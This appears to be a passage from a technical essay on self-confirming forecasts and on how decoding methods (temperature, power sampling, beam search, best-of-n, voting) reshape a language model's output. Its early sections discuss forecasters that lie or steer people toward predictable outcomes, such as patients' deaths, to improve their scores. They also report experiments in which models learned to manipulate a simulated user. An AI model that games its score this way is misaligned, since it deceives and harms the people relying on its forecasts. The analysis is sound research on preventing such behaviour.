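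Repeated risk minimisation also searches over all possible announcements in every round, but it scores them differently. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that searching produces false forecasts and learning produces honest ones. Suppose a program has a hundred candidate forecasts for the bank, spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it scores all of them against a run probability of 0.476, it returns one close to 0.476. With the same candidates and the same amount of search, it returns about 0.97 if it scores each forecast against the run probability that announcing it would cause.

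### Honest forecasts with bad consequences

A forecast at a fixed point is accurate, but the outcome may still be terrible. Honest updating from 0.59 ends at 0.1, and from 0.61 it ends at 0.9, so a small difference in the first forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive. Oesterheld and colleagues still think that a system that updates this way would probably be safer than one that maximises its score, since its forecasts are reliable and it doesn't select among fixed points for a purpose. Even if restricted to honest forecasts, a score-maximiser would choose one of the two outer fixed points over 0.6 under any strictly proper scoring rule.

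Hudson gives a medical example in which no single honest forecast exists. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any forecast above 70% is far too high because it triggers the extra care, and any forecast up to 70% is too low because it doesn't. A forecaster trained by ordinary gradient descent would keep crossing the threshold. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, at which these patients don't get the extra care and their risk of death stays at 90%.

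Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always overcome the lack of a fixed point by randomising, and can learn to do so efficiently from data. In the hospital, it could announce 70% for five patients in seven and slightly more than 70% for the other two. The average mortality would then be 70%, as announced, but five in seven patients would go without care that would probably have saved them.

Such forecasts can even be the least accurate available. In Perdomo's example, the outcome's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is at most one half, and one percentage point below it otherwise. A forecaster that alternates between one half and a number just above it passes every reasonable test of calibration, but its expected squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. Always forecasting 0 or always forecasting 1 gives an error of 0.01.

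Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should steer outcomes as well as describe them. Oesterheld and colleagues would ideally want a powerful AI forecaster not to think about its influence at all. The disagreement is partly about who chooses the outcomes to steer toward. Steering makes sense if people have decided which outcomes they want, such as fewer deaths. An accuracy score doesn't reflect any such decision and rewards any predictable outcome. Hudson writes that "a dead human is more predictable than a live one", so a forecaster scored only on accuracy could be rewarded for steering toward deaths.

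### Making predictors compete

One way to limit a forecast's influence is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. The hospital would ask for the risk of death with and without extra care. The forecasts could then affect the patient only through the hospital's choice between the two.

The forecaster can still influence the choice. If it honestly reports a risk of 20% with care and 90% without, the hospital provides care and the expected logarithmic score is −0.50. If it claims that care raises the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds care, and its accurate forecast of 90% without care has a better expected score, −0.33. Nobody discovers the lie, because no patient receives care. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule removes this problem in general, even if the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action.

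Hudson's solution is to ask two or more predictors and reward each one with the difference between its own score and the average score of the others. Suppose the hospital could make the outcome more predictable by withholding care. Two honest predictors would both score better, but the difference between their scores would stay at zero, so neither would gain anything by steering the hospital.

How the hospital uses the forecasts also matters. In one version of the design, it believes the most favourable forecast for each action. If one predictor falsely claims that care is deadly, its rival can report the true 20%. The hospital then provides care, and the predictor that lied loses once the outcome is known. If a predictor falsely claims that withholding care is safe, the hospital withholds it, and an honest rival wins. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by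 changing only its own report, the hospital chooses the action it would prefer if it knew the true probabilities. The proof assumes that all the predictors know these probabilities.

A second theorem is that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition works. Hudson infers that the right incentives are unlikely to appear by accident, so developers would have to build them in.

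The experiment used a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user with random preferences chose actions based on a model's forecasts. Hudson's training deliberately rewarded the models for influencing the user's choice. One group of models had no protection against this incentive. Each of the others competed with an identical copy of itself or with a slightly different version made by randomly switching off parts of the network.

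The unprotected models became the most accurate about whichever action the user took, because they steered the user towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the benefit to the user levelled off early. The competing models kept improving on both measures, and their users ended up better off. In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the user. Competition between slightly different versions reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it.

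These models learned to manipulate during training, so the behaviour was in their weights. The experiment supports the theory's account of incentives, but it did not vary the decoder, so it did not test inference-time search.

### What a text decoder would need

The forecaster in these proofs uses knowledge of f, or at least beliefs about it, to choose what to announce. A decoder that searches for probable text instead compares the probabilities of possible continuations of the prompt. When asked about the bank, it returns "10%" rather than "97%" if "10%" is the more probable text, even if announcing "97%" would score better after readers had reacted.

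Pretraining on existing documents does not train a model to account for its own influence, as Byrnes argued, but a developer could introduce a scorer that does account for it. For example, a reward model could be trained on how a newspaper's past forecasts turned out. Those results already include the effect of publication, so the reward model would learn roughly the expected score in the table above. Best-of-n with that scorer would favour forecasts near 0.97 if the language model generated any, even if the language model had learned nothing about bank runs or its own influence. The search would still favour a forecast because of the outcome it causes, even though the score would come from outside the generating model and reflect real events.

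Maxwell's beam search is an intermediate case, because the model's ordinary knowledge of how readers behave can affect which announcement the search selects. But its score is the probability of the whole token sequence, which can be high for reasons unrelated to the forecast's accuracy.

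## Proofs about what each decoder does to the base distribution

A text can have a high probability without being accurate if whatever follows its answer is easy to predict. Byrnes's solar-cell story relied on this, and interstice replied that it matters only if the decoder searches for the most probable text. We can check that reply with a small example, which also shows that different decoders can amplify opposite answers.

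### Two answers and twelve texts

Suppose a model answers a question with either A or B and then adds one sentence. It answers A with probability 0.6 and follows it with one of ten equally likely sentences. It answers B with probability 0.4 and follows it with one sentence with probability 0.9 or another with probability 0.1. In the solar-cell story, A would be pyrite, which could lead to many different articles, and B would be hematite, which nearly always leads to the same one. To keep the arithmetic short, each answer and each sentence counts as one token.

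Multiplying gives the base distribution over the twelve possible texts. Each of the ten texts that begin with A has a probability of 0.06, and the two that begin with B have probabilities of 0.36 and 0.04. A is therefore the more probable answer, with a total probability of 0.6, but the single most probable text (the mode) begins with B.

| Decoder | How often it returns B | Distance from the base distribution (nats) |
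|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 40% | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 31% | 0.04 |
| Greedy decoding | never | 2.81 |
| Power distribution, power 2 | 78% | 0.36 |
| Beam search, width 2 | always | 1.02 |
| Best-of-4, ranked by likelihood | 83% | 0.48 |
| Majority vote of five | 32% | 0.01 |

The weights are the same in every row, and no decoder uses evidence about which answer is true. The distances are KL divergences. The figure for greedy decoding assumes that the decoder always breaks the tie between A's ten sentences the same way, and the figure for voting assumes that voting returns one of the drafts that gave the winning answer. Greedy decoding moves further from the base distribution than beam search, and in the opposite direction.

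### Why temperature differs from the power distribution

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each next-token probability and then rescales the results to add up to one. For the first token, 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, so B's probability is 0.16/0.52, or 31%, regardless of which sentences could follow.

The power distribution with power 2 squares the probability of each whole text instead. A's ten texts then have a total weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036, and B's two texts have 0.36² + 0.04² = 0.1312. B's share is 0.1312/0.1672, or 78%.

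*Power-SMC* (2026) explains that the difference comes from when the weights are rescaled. Squaring lowers the weight of each of A's ten sentences from 0.1 to 0.01, so their total weight falls from 1 to 0.1. Temperature sampling immediately rescales that total to 1, so A isn't penalized for having many possible continuations. The power distribution rescales only once, over complete texts, so A is still penalized.

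Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed sampling from the power distribution to improve a model's reasoning without training it. They say that low-temperature sampling is commonly mistaken for the same thing. Under the power distribution, an answer's weight is the sum of the squared probabilities of its texts, whereas at low temperature it is the square of the sum of those probabilities.

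Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, proved that the two methods differ by exactly one factor. If the power is α, the power distribution gives a next token a a weight of

$$p(a)^{\alpha}\,\zeta(a), \qquad \zeta(a) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid a)^{\alpha},$$

where c runs over every way of completing the text after a. The first part, p(a)<sup>α</sup>, is what temperature sampling uses at a temperature of 1/α. The second part, ζ(a), is a lookahead factor, which depends only on what could come afterwards. It equals 1 if the rest of the text is certain and gets smaller as the possibilities multiply.

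In the example, the lookahead factor is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for A and 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 for B. Multiplying each factor by the squared probability of its answer gives 0.036 and 0.1312 again. The two methods agree at the last token because no tokens follow it. After answer B, both choose B's usual sentence about 99% of the time.

For power 2, one divided by the lookahead factor can be read as an effective number of continuations, which is 10 for A and about 1.2 for B. At temperature 0.5, the odds are 2.25 to 1 in favour of A. The power distribution divides those odds by 8.2, the ratio of the two effective numbers, which makes them about 3.6 to 1 in favour of B. Tomihari and Sato (2026) proved in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* that, in general, the gap between the two methods depends only on the Rényi entropy of the continuations, a measure of how spread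 out they are.

Under the power distribution, an answer can beat a more probable rival if its continuation is more certain. Karan and Du give a condition for the extreme case, in which one answer has a single certain continuation and its rival has N equally likely ones. The first answer wins if its probability is more than the rival's divided by N<sup>1−1/α</sup>, where α is the power. With a power of 2, an answer with a certain continuation would beat A, which has ten equally likely continuations, at any probability above 0.19. If A had a thousand, a probability of 0.02 would be enough.

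Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proved that the outputs of the two methods can be almost completely different, even for texts of two tokens. For example, suppose one answer has a probability of 1/11 and a single continuation, while the other has a probability of 10/11 and 10,000 equally likely continuations. Sampling at temperature 0.5 returns the rarer answer about 1% of the time, compared with about 99% for sampling with power 2.

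The lookahead factor can also favour the more common answer. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example with the same first-step probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, in which the more common answer also has the more predictable continuation. Temperature 0.5 again gives the less common answer 31%, because it uses only the first-step probabilities, while power 2 gives it 21%. All of these methods make the common answer more likely on questions like this, so a test using them could not distinguish the methods.

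Small differences in predictability also build up over a long text. Suppose that after A every word has an effective 2 options, and after B every word has 1.9, whatever came before. After 100 words, B's lookahead factor is about 170 times A's. With power 2 and the same starting probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, B gets 99% of the probability. Real words are not independent like this, but the calculation suggests that the power distribution may treat two continuations very differently even when a reader notices no difference in their predictability.

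### Large powers, the mode and beam search

Raising the power makes the most probable text dominate. In the example, B's usual text is 6 times as probable as any one of A's texts in the base distribution, 36 times at power 2 and 1,296 times at power 4. B's share passes one half at a power of about 1.25 and reaches 99% at power 4. As the power goes to infinity, the probability of every text except the most probable one goes to zero (if several texts tie for first place, they share the probability). Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 instead reduces B's share from 40% to 16%, and temperature zero is greedy decoding, which never returns B.

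Beam search tries to find the mode directly. With a beam of two, it keeps both A and B after the first token, then compares all twelve complete texts and returns the one with probability 0.36. With a beam of one, it keeps only A, so it cannot return any text that starts with B.

Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, explain that reaching the most probable text may require a less probable token at one step, which allows a compensatory decision later. In the example, this means choosing B and then B's usual sentence. The paper proves that greedy decoding is equivalent to a search that maximises the text's log-probability minus a penalty for departing from the best next token at each step, provided the penalty is large enough. In the example, B's usual text has a log-probability advantage of ln 6, or about 1.79, but its departure at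 the first step incurs a penalty of (ln 1.5)², or about 0.164, times the penalty's strength. A scores higher once that strength is above about 10.9. Beam search has a similar equivalent, with the penalty applied to the whole set of texts in the beam.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes beam search as approximately maximising a text's probability, but Meister and colleagues point out that it has no formal guarantee of returning the mode or even coming close. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (2021) treats exact search as beam search with an infinitely wide beam, and beam search is certain to return the mode only in that limit.

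Beam width matters a great deal for the rare string described in *Steering Behaviour*, which follows the word "this" once in 10,000 times and leads to an endless run of "a". Suppose that every ordinary word has four equally likely options, and that every token of the odd string after the first is certain. After six words, 4,096 ordinary texts are each more probable than the odd string, so a beam narrower than 4,097 will have dropped it. After seven words, the odd string is the most probable text. The plea from the GPU has the same structure, so an ordinary beam search would very likely miss it, even though a perfect search for the mode would return it.

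Better search methods can reduce this problem. Lookahead beam search, from *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* (2023), ranks each unfinished text by its current score plus the best score it can reach within a set number of further steps. In the A and B example, a lookahead of one step makes even a beam of one choose B.

Exact search is also more practical than you might expect from the number of possible texts. As *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) explains, adding tokens can never raise a text's probability. Once a search has found a complete text with a probability of 1 in 5,000, it can discard every unfinished text that is less probable than that. For some translation models, this finds the mode after examining fewer than a million unfinished texts. The search takes longer when the model's probability is spread more evenly across possible texts.

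### Samplers that approximate the power distribution

Nobody can sample directly from the power distribution for texts of realistic length, because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du instead use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard workaround. It starts with a draft, picks a random position, and rewrites everything from there. It compares the probabilities of the two versions to decide whether to keep the new one, then repeats the process.

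In a simplified version of the sampler for this example, every proposal is a fresh draw from the base distribution. With power 2, the sampler always accepts a text more probable than the current one, and it accepts a less probable text with a probability equal to the new text's probability divided by the current text's. It therefore always replaces one of A's texts with B's usual text when that is proposed, but accepts the reverse swap only one time in six. Starting from plain sampling, B's share rises from 40% to 57% after one step and 67% after two, and it settles at 78%. Maxwell expected this increase with more search from a machine that keeps revising its story.

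The sampler can take too long to settle on longer texts. If it picks the position to rewrite from at random in a text of 500 tokens, it rewrites the first token only about one time in 500. The rest of the time, it rewrites only text that follows the existing answer. Zhou and colleagues analyzed a simplified model in which each text contains a few important decisions among many routine tokens. They proved that the number of steps needed grows at least in proportion to the text's length divided by the position of the first decision. If the sampler instead rewrites from points where the model's uncertainty jumps, the number of steps grows only with the number of decisions.

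Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that three published samplers do not reach the power distribution at realistic budgets. One of them, sequential Monte Carlo, extends many drafts in parallel, weights them, and periodically replaces low-weight drafts with copies of high-weight ones. In a run with 64 drafts, the weight had concentrated on the equivalent of about eight of them within 64 tokens, and all the drafts left at the end descended from only six openings. Changing the power made little difference to how probable the outputs were. Talwar and colleagues conclude that these samplers are searches for probable text and are closer to beam search than their mathematics suggests.

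### Best-of-n and voting

Best-of-n never has to compute a sum over all texts, so its effect is easier to calculate. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact formula. Let F(y) be the probability that a random draft scores no higher than the text y, and let F<sup>−</sup>(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two texts have the same score, best-of-n returns y with probability

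$$F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

If the scorer is the model's own likelihood, B's usual text ranks first. A random draft scores lower with probability 0.64, so best-of-4 returns B's usual text with probability 1 − 0.64⁴, or 83%, and best-of-16 returns it 99.9% of the time. More drafts bring the result closer to the mode, as a higher power does.

Majority vote returns the answer that most of the same drafts give. With five drafts, at least three are A with probability 0.68. The probability of a majority for A rises to 0.85 with 25 drafts and 0.98 with 101. More computation therefore makes majority vote nearly certain to return A and the other decoder nearly certain to return B, even though the weights and the question are the same.

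This is because voting adds up all the drafts that give the same answer before comparing answers, so it doesn't matter whether A's 60% is spread over ten texts or ten million. Likelihood ranking compares individual texts, so it favours the answer with the more predictable aftermath. Both decoders rely on self-scores, so both can produce self-confirming outputs.

Combining the two can reverse the vote. If five samples come from the power distribution with power 2 instead of the base distribution, the majority picks B 93% of the time. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) describes another reversal, in which sharpening makes correct texts more probable overall but makes the majority answer wrong. Suppose three different solutions reach the right answer, each with probability 0.1, and one solution with probability 0.2 reaches a wrong answer. The remaining probability of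 0.5 is spread over thousands of rare texts with many different answers. With power 2, the rare texts almost vanish. The right answer rises from 30% to 43%, but the wrong one rises from 20% to 57% and wins the vote.

### A limit on how far best-of-n can go

Best-of-n with any scorer can make a text at most n times as likely, because the text has to appear among the n drafts before the scorer can choose it. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the exact factor when each individual text has a negligible probability. A text that scores better than a share u of all drafts becomes n u<sup>n−1</sup> times as likely. For the best text, u is 1 and the factor is n.

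The rare string from *Steering Behaviour* would therefore appear at most 1% of the time under best-of-100, even if the scorer ranked it highest, whereas a search for the mode has no such limit.

Averaging the logarithm of this factor gives the KL divergence. Since the shares u are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base distribution,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

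This limit is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 4.55 for n = 256. The formula does not include the scorer, so the limit is the same for a model's own likelihood, a reward model or a human judge.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound on the distance, though researchers had treated it as exact for several years. Their proof assumes that the model has finitely many possible outputs and that no two have the same score. The proof still covers random tie-breaking, because breaking ties at random gives a mixture of fixed rankings, and a mixture cannot be further from the base distribution than its components are on average. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to a broader class of models, including ones with continuous outputs.

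The bound is nearly exact when the drafts are almost certain to differ. If δ is the probability of the most likely text, the bound's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 256 and no text more likely than one in a billion, this limit is about 0.0001 nats. For short answers, the bound can be far too high. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the scorer prefers 1. The true distance never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, but the bound keeps growing with n.

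The A and B example is also a case of this kind, because one text has a probability of 0.36. With ties broken at random, the true distance for best-of-4 is 0.48 nats, against a bound of 0.64. For best-of-16 it is 1.01 against 1.84, and for best-of-256 it is 1.02 against 4.55. At best-of-256 the decoder returns the same text practically every time, so the distance can barely increase further.

### The target comes from the scorer

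A common way to describe what a search is aiming for is to ask which distribution over texts gets the best average score, minus a charge for moving away from the base distribution. If r(y) is the score and β is the charge per nat, the answer is

$$q(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

Tomihari and Sato derive the power distribution from this formula. If the score is the model's own log-likelihood, the exponential becomes p(y)^(1/β), which gives the power distribution with power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1, the power is 2, and B gets 78% in the example. With the same weights and β, but an outside score of 1 for texts that answer A and 0 for the others, A's share rises from 60% to 80%.

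The same happens with best-of-n. Best-of-4 returns A 17% of the time when it ranks drafts by likelihood, and 97% of the time when it uses a program that checks the answer and accepts only A.

Tree search also takes its target from the score it is given. In a tree with only twelve complete texts, a search can examine all of them and return the one with the highest score. If the score is likelihood, that text begins with B. If the score is the share of other drafts that reach the same answer, or the verdict of a program that accepts only A, the text begins with A. Monte Carlo tree search usually averages the scores of the texts below each branch, but here it chooses the same branches. When the score is likelihood, for example, texts sampled after B average 0.33 and those sampled after A average 0.06.

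The sampler from Ji and colleagues is a small tree search. For each promising next token, it generates several continuations and uses them to estimate the lookahead factor. With power 2, this estimate is the average probability of the continuations. Every continuation of A has probability 0.1, and the continuations of B average 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If an engineer replaced the average probability with the share of continuations that pass a test, almost the same program would search for text that passes the test.

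This fixes only the target of a complete search. In a large tree, a search never reaches most branches, and many versions use the model's own probabilities to decide where to look. A search that uses an outside scorer also depends on the accuracy of its scores, and an imperfect reward model can lead it towards texts that only look good.

A self-score can still be useful. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses the model's own log-likelihood as a reward, with the most probable text as the target, and calls the process sharpening. Tomihari and Sato explain that this can improve answers without adding information because the good answer may already be the most probable text but hard to find by sampling. The gain then comes from the computation used to find it. In the example, ranking by likelihood makes the output much more accurate than plain sampling if B is correct, but much less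 accurate if A is correct.

Tomihari and Sato also show that, in general, increasing the power improves average quality if quality and log-likelihood have a positive covariance under the power distribution, which roughly means that better texts tend to be more probable. Whether this holds depends on the model and the question, so it can't be derived from the mathematics of the decoder alone.

### Do real models have distributions like this?

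The proofs show that changing only the decoder can change how often an answer is produced from never to always, and that plain sampling doesn't favor an answer for having a predictable continuation. They don't show how often real models encounter cases like A and B, where the less common answer has the more predictable continuation. If common answers usually have predictable continuations too, likelihood search and voting will mostly pick the same answer.

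Part of the difficulty is that the lookahead factor is the same no matter why the text after B is predictable. B might be a well-established fact that everyone explains in the same way, or the text after it might be a stock phrase or a justification that the model produces for almost any answer.

Likelihood search might also favour an answer just because it is short. Every extra token lowers a text's probability, so an answer followed immediately by the end of the text has a large advantage. Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned models to match the power distribution more closely than approximate samplers do, and one model without instruction training collapsed into overly short outputs. The samplers avoided this because they didn't match the distribution closely enough. A study would therefore have to rule out length before attributing such a preference to self-confirmation.

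The strength of the effect also varies between questions at the same setting. Yang, Sun and Ma show that for powers slightly above 1, the distance from the base distribution is approximately (α − 1)²/2 times the variance of the log-likelihood across texts. A given power does almost nothing when all the plausible texts are about equally probable, but it can leave only a handful of them likely when their probabilities differ widely. An average over many questions could hide a strong effect on a few of them.

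One could measure the lookahead factor directly by forcing a model to begin with each answer in turn, sampling many continuations, and averaging their probabilities. This works for the twelve-text example but is unreliable for long texts. Talwar and colleagues note that the likelihoods of continuations hundreds of tokens long can differ by hundreds of nats, so the most probable sample almost entirely determines the average. It is easier to run different decoders on the same weights and compare their outputs.

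## Experiments on likelihood-seeking decoders with fixed weights

The oldest of these comparisons concern repetition. In 2019, Ari Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to the bland, repetitive text that beam search and low-temperature sampling can produce. They and later researchers also found that once a model has repeated a passage, it assigns a higher probability to repeating it again. A loop is therefore a simple case of self-confirming text, since its words are probable because they appeared before, and nothing outside the text supports them. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) report that loops became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but came back with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer.

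### Loops in reasoning models

Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models 60 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They collected 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as a loop if it contained the same run of 30 consecutive words or word pieces at least 20 times. When they tried a looser definition, with runs of 10 that appeared 10 times, nearly all the extra cases were harmless, such as a formula that the solution needed often.

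At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), all nine models looped. Three Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had distilled (trained on text from a stronger model), looped in 76%, 49% and 37% of their responses, respectively. Another distilled model, OpenThinker3 1.5B, looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. Looping was more common on harder problems. OpenThinker3 1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest third and 13% at the easiest third.

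Two models from Microsoft's Phi-4 family looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then repeated sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text" until they ran out of space. These sentences are strictly self-referential because they describe what the model will output next, and they are false because the model outputs another such sentence instead.

Loops became rarer in every model as the temperature rose and had largely disappeared at the higher settings. Each model's weights were fixed, so this change came from the decoder. However, OpenThinker3 1.5B and its teacher looped at different rates (30% and 4%) with the same greedy decoder, and that difference came from their weights.

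### Why greedy decoding gets stuck

Pipis and colleagues attribute looping to errors in learning, meaning that the weights give the wrong probabilities to the next step. A student model that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher. To study how such errors lead to loops, they trained small networks on an artificial puzzle in which a walker leaves a start point, comes to a junction with five paths, and has to reach a goal at the end of one of them. In the training examples, the walker moves towards the goal 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time.

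Going back is easy to learn, but choosing the right path at the junction is hard. A model that cannot tell the paths apart does best in training by giving 30% probability to going back and splitting the other 70% equally, so each path gets 14%. Greedy decoding picks the most likely option, so it goes back every time it reaches the junction. With these probabilities, sampling would go back on 30% of visits at temperature 1, 48% at 0.5 and 81% at 0.25. Pipis and colleagues call this tendency to go back risk aversion. In their experiment, greedy decoding solved 5% of the puzzles, whereas choosing a path at random would have solved 20%.

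The solar-cell story has the same structure. Moving on is more than twice as probable as going back, but its probability is divided among five options, and a decoder that picks the single most probable option doesn't add them up. In the puzzle, the probability is divided at the next token, so a decoder can make this mistake without looking ahead.

Loops can also arise when no part of the task is hard to learn. In another version of the puzzle, the walker tries the five paths at random and returns to the start after each dead end. The trained model gave each path close to the correct probability of 20%, but it tended to make the same small errors on each visit to the junction. Greedy decoding therefore kept choosing the path that the model rated slightly higher, and it visited the path it chose most often about 12 times per puzzle on average. It solved 44% of the puzzles, while sampling solved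 about 99% at every positive temperature tested.

The model's preference for a path came at least partly from its weights. Its second choice at the junction also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, and having just taken that path cannot be the reason, because greedy decoding never takes the second choice. When Pipis and colleagues changed the training examples to favour paths that the walker had not yet tried, greedy decoding stopped repeating itself altogether.

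A further experiment reproduced self-reinforcing repetition. The researchers replaced one training example in a thousand with a walk that went back and forth forever. These examples were too few to affect the start of a walk, but once the model had begun to loop, its probability of going back rose towards 1. Without them, the probability stayed roughly constant. A model can evidently learn from very little data that repeated text continues to repeat, and greedy decoding then makes it almost impossible to leave the loop.

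Pipis and colleagues call raising the temperature a stopgap because it gets the model out of loops without correcting the probabilities that led into them. In a version of the hard puzzle where the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the model averaged 67 steps at temperature 1, while a perfect learner averaged 25. When the errors were small, as in the puzzle with five equally good paths, the model's walks were as short as the perfect learner's. Real models resembled the hard puzzle case, in that the OpenThinker3 students rarely looped at high temperatures but still wrote much longer solutions than their teacher.

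Results on one AIME problem also suggest that the weights contribute to looping. The student, OpenThinker3 1.5B, kept restating how to put two letters in alphabetical order. The researchers cut its text just before the final loop and had both the student and its teacher continue from there 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a useful insight, compared with one of the student's. Sampling could get the student out of the loop, but it rarely led to a useful insight.

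### Beam search that stops early

Greedy decoding never compares whole texts, so these results do not show what a search for probable text would do. Such a search might well favour loops, because each further token of an established loop barely lowers the text's probability, as with the row of zeros after the plea from the GPU.

Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, found that the effect of beam search on repetition depends on when the search stops. Their company used a language model to explain the code of financial software. Under greedy decoding, 75–80% of batch runs slowed down badly because the model repeated a rule, a method name or a closing line until it reached the length limit. With beam search and a beam width of five, the repetition rate was 0% when the search stopped as soon as it had five finished texts, but 60% when it kept looking for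 better ones.

Both versions ranked texts by the model's own probabilities, so the scorer does not explain the difference. Wang and colleagues argue that continuing the search can lead it back into repetition. The stopping rule probably helps because a loop never reaches an end marker, so it cannot be one of the five finished texts. This was one company's application, and the rule might work less well for a model that can end a repetitive text normally. Still, the result is a counterexample to the view that beam search always makes repetition worse. Fine-tuning the model to prefer texts without repetition also reduced all three kinds of loop, which again shows that changing either the decoder or the weights can reduce repetition.

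### Defending an early mistake

A model can also confirm itself by inventing support for an answer it has already given, without repeating any words. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested this with 1,500 yes-or-no questions. A third were about whether a number was prime, a third about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and a third about whether a list of flights connected two cities.

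ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always began with "yes" or "no". ChatGPT was wrong on 60% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83%, and both then justified their wrong answers. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 was not prime because it was 13 × 745, but in a separate conversation it answered correctly that 13 does not divide 9677. Averaged over the three kinds of question, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false justifications when given them alone, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call such errors snowballed hallucinations, because the model would not have made them without the earlier mistake.

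These figures come from greedy decoding. At temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9, ChatGPT's error rate stayed between 58% and 60%, and GPT-4's between 81% and 84%. The share of justifications that the models could recognise as false hardly changed either. The experiment did not include temperature 1, but 0.9 is close to plain sampling. If the models had given the possible opening words similar probabilities, sampling would have changed many of the answers and brought the error rates closer to 50%. The weights therefore seem to have strongly favoured the wrong answer from the start, and sharpening the distribution seems to have had little effect on the error rates.

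Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step", the models reasoned before answering, and error rates fell to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. Most of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers still contained claims that it could identify as false.

Zhang and colleagues suggested that beam search might prevent snowballing. It could keep both "yes" and "no" until it had generated some of the explanation, and the false explanation might be less probable. They could not test this because OpenAI's interface did not offer beam search.

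The choice of questions would matter in such a test. In all three of their sets, the wrong answer needs an invented detail (a factor, a senator or a flight) and the correct answer needs none. Suppose a model gives "not prime" a probability of 0.7, followed by one of ten equally likely factorisations, and "prime" a probability of 0.3, followed by one stock sentence. The most probable text that says "not prime" has a probability of 0.07, so beam search returns "prime". Since every number in the set was prime, beam search would appear to prevent snowballing. But it would also return "prime" for a composite number if the model gave the same probabilities. A fair test would also need questions whose correct answer requires the detail, such as whether a composite number is prime.

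*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) looked for snowballing in long factual answers from Qwen3 models. Another model checked each claim by searching the web. A claim was more likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported, by a factor that rose from 1.08 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 1.71 for one with 8 billion. The larger models made fewer unsupported claims overall, but those claims more often came in runs.

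Some of this clustering could come from the subject, since a passage about an obscure person will contain several claims that are hard to get right. Chakrabarti tried to limit this by using only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. The main results used each model's standard sampling settings, but the factor was also above 1 and rose with model size under greedy decoding and at temperature 0.5. Like the temperature results from Zhang and colleagues, this suggests that snowballing does not depend on a particular decoder.

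A decoder with outside information can nevertheless reduce the unsupported claims that follow an initial one. Chakrabarti compared each model's next-token probabilities with those of a stronger model. Where the two disagreed by more than a set amount, the decoder lowered the probability of tokens for which the disagreement was far from its average, but left the average disagreement unchanged. In six models from three families, this removed 35–74% of the unsupported claims that followed the first one in an answer. Chakrabarti describes the result as an upper limit on what such a method could achieve, because most users don't have a stronger model to run alongside their own.

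Semantic entropy, a common warning sign for fabrication, measures how much a model's samples differ in meaning. Chakrabarti found that it was about 30% lower for the later claims in a run of fabrications than for the claim that began the run. The model's samples agreed more once it had committed to the error, so a self-score would have been less useful at that point.

### Better answers from probable text

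Karan and Du used the decoder's preference for probable text to improve answers, whereas in the experiments described so far it was harmful or made little difference. They tested the draft-rewriting sampler described earlier, which approximates the power distribution and uses no outside score.

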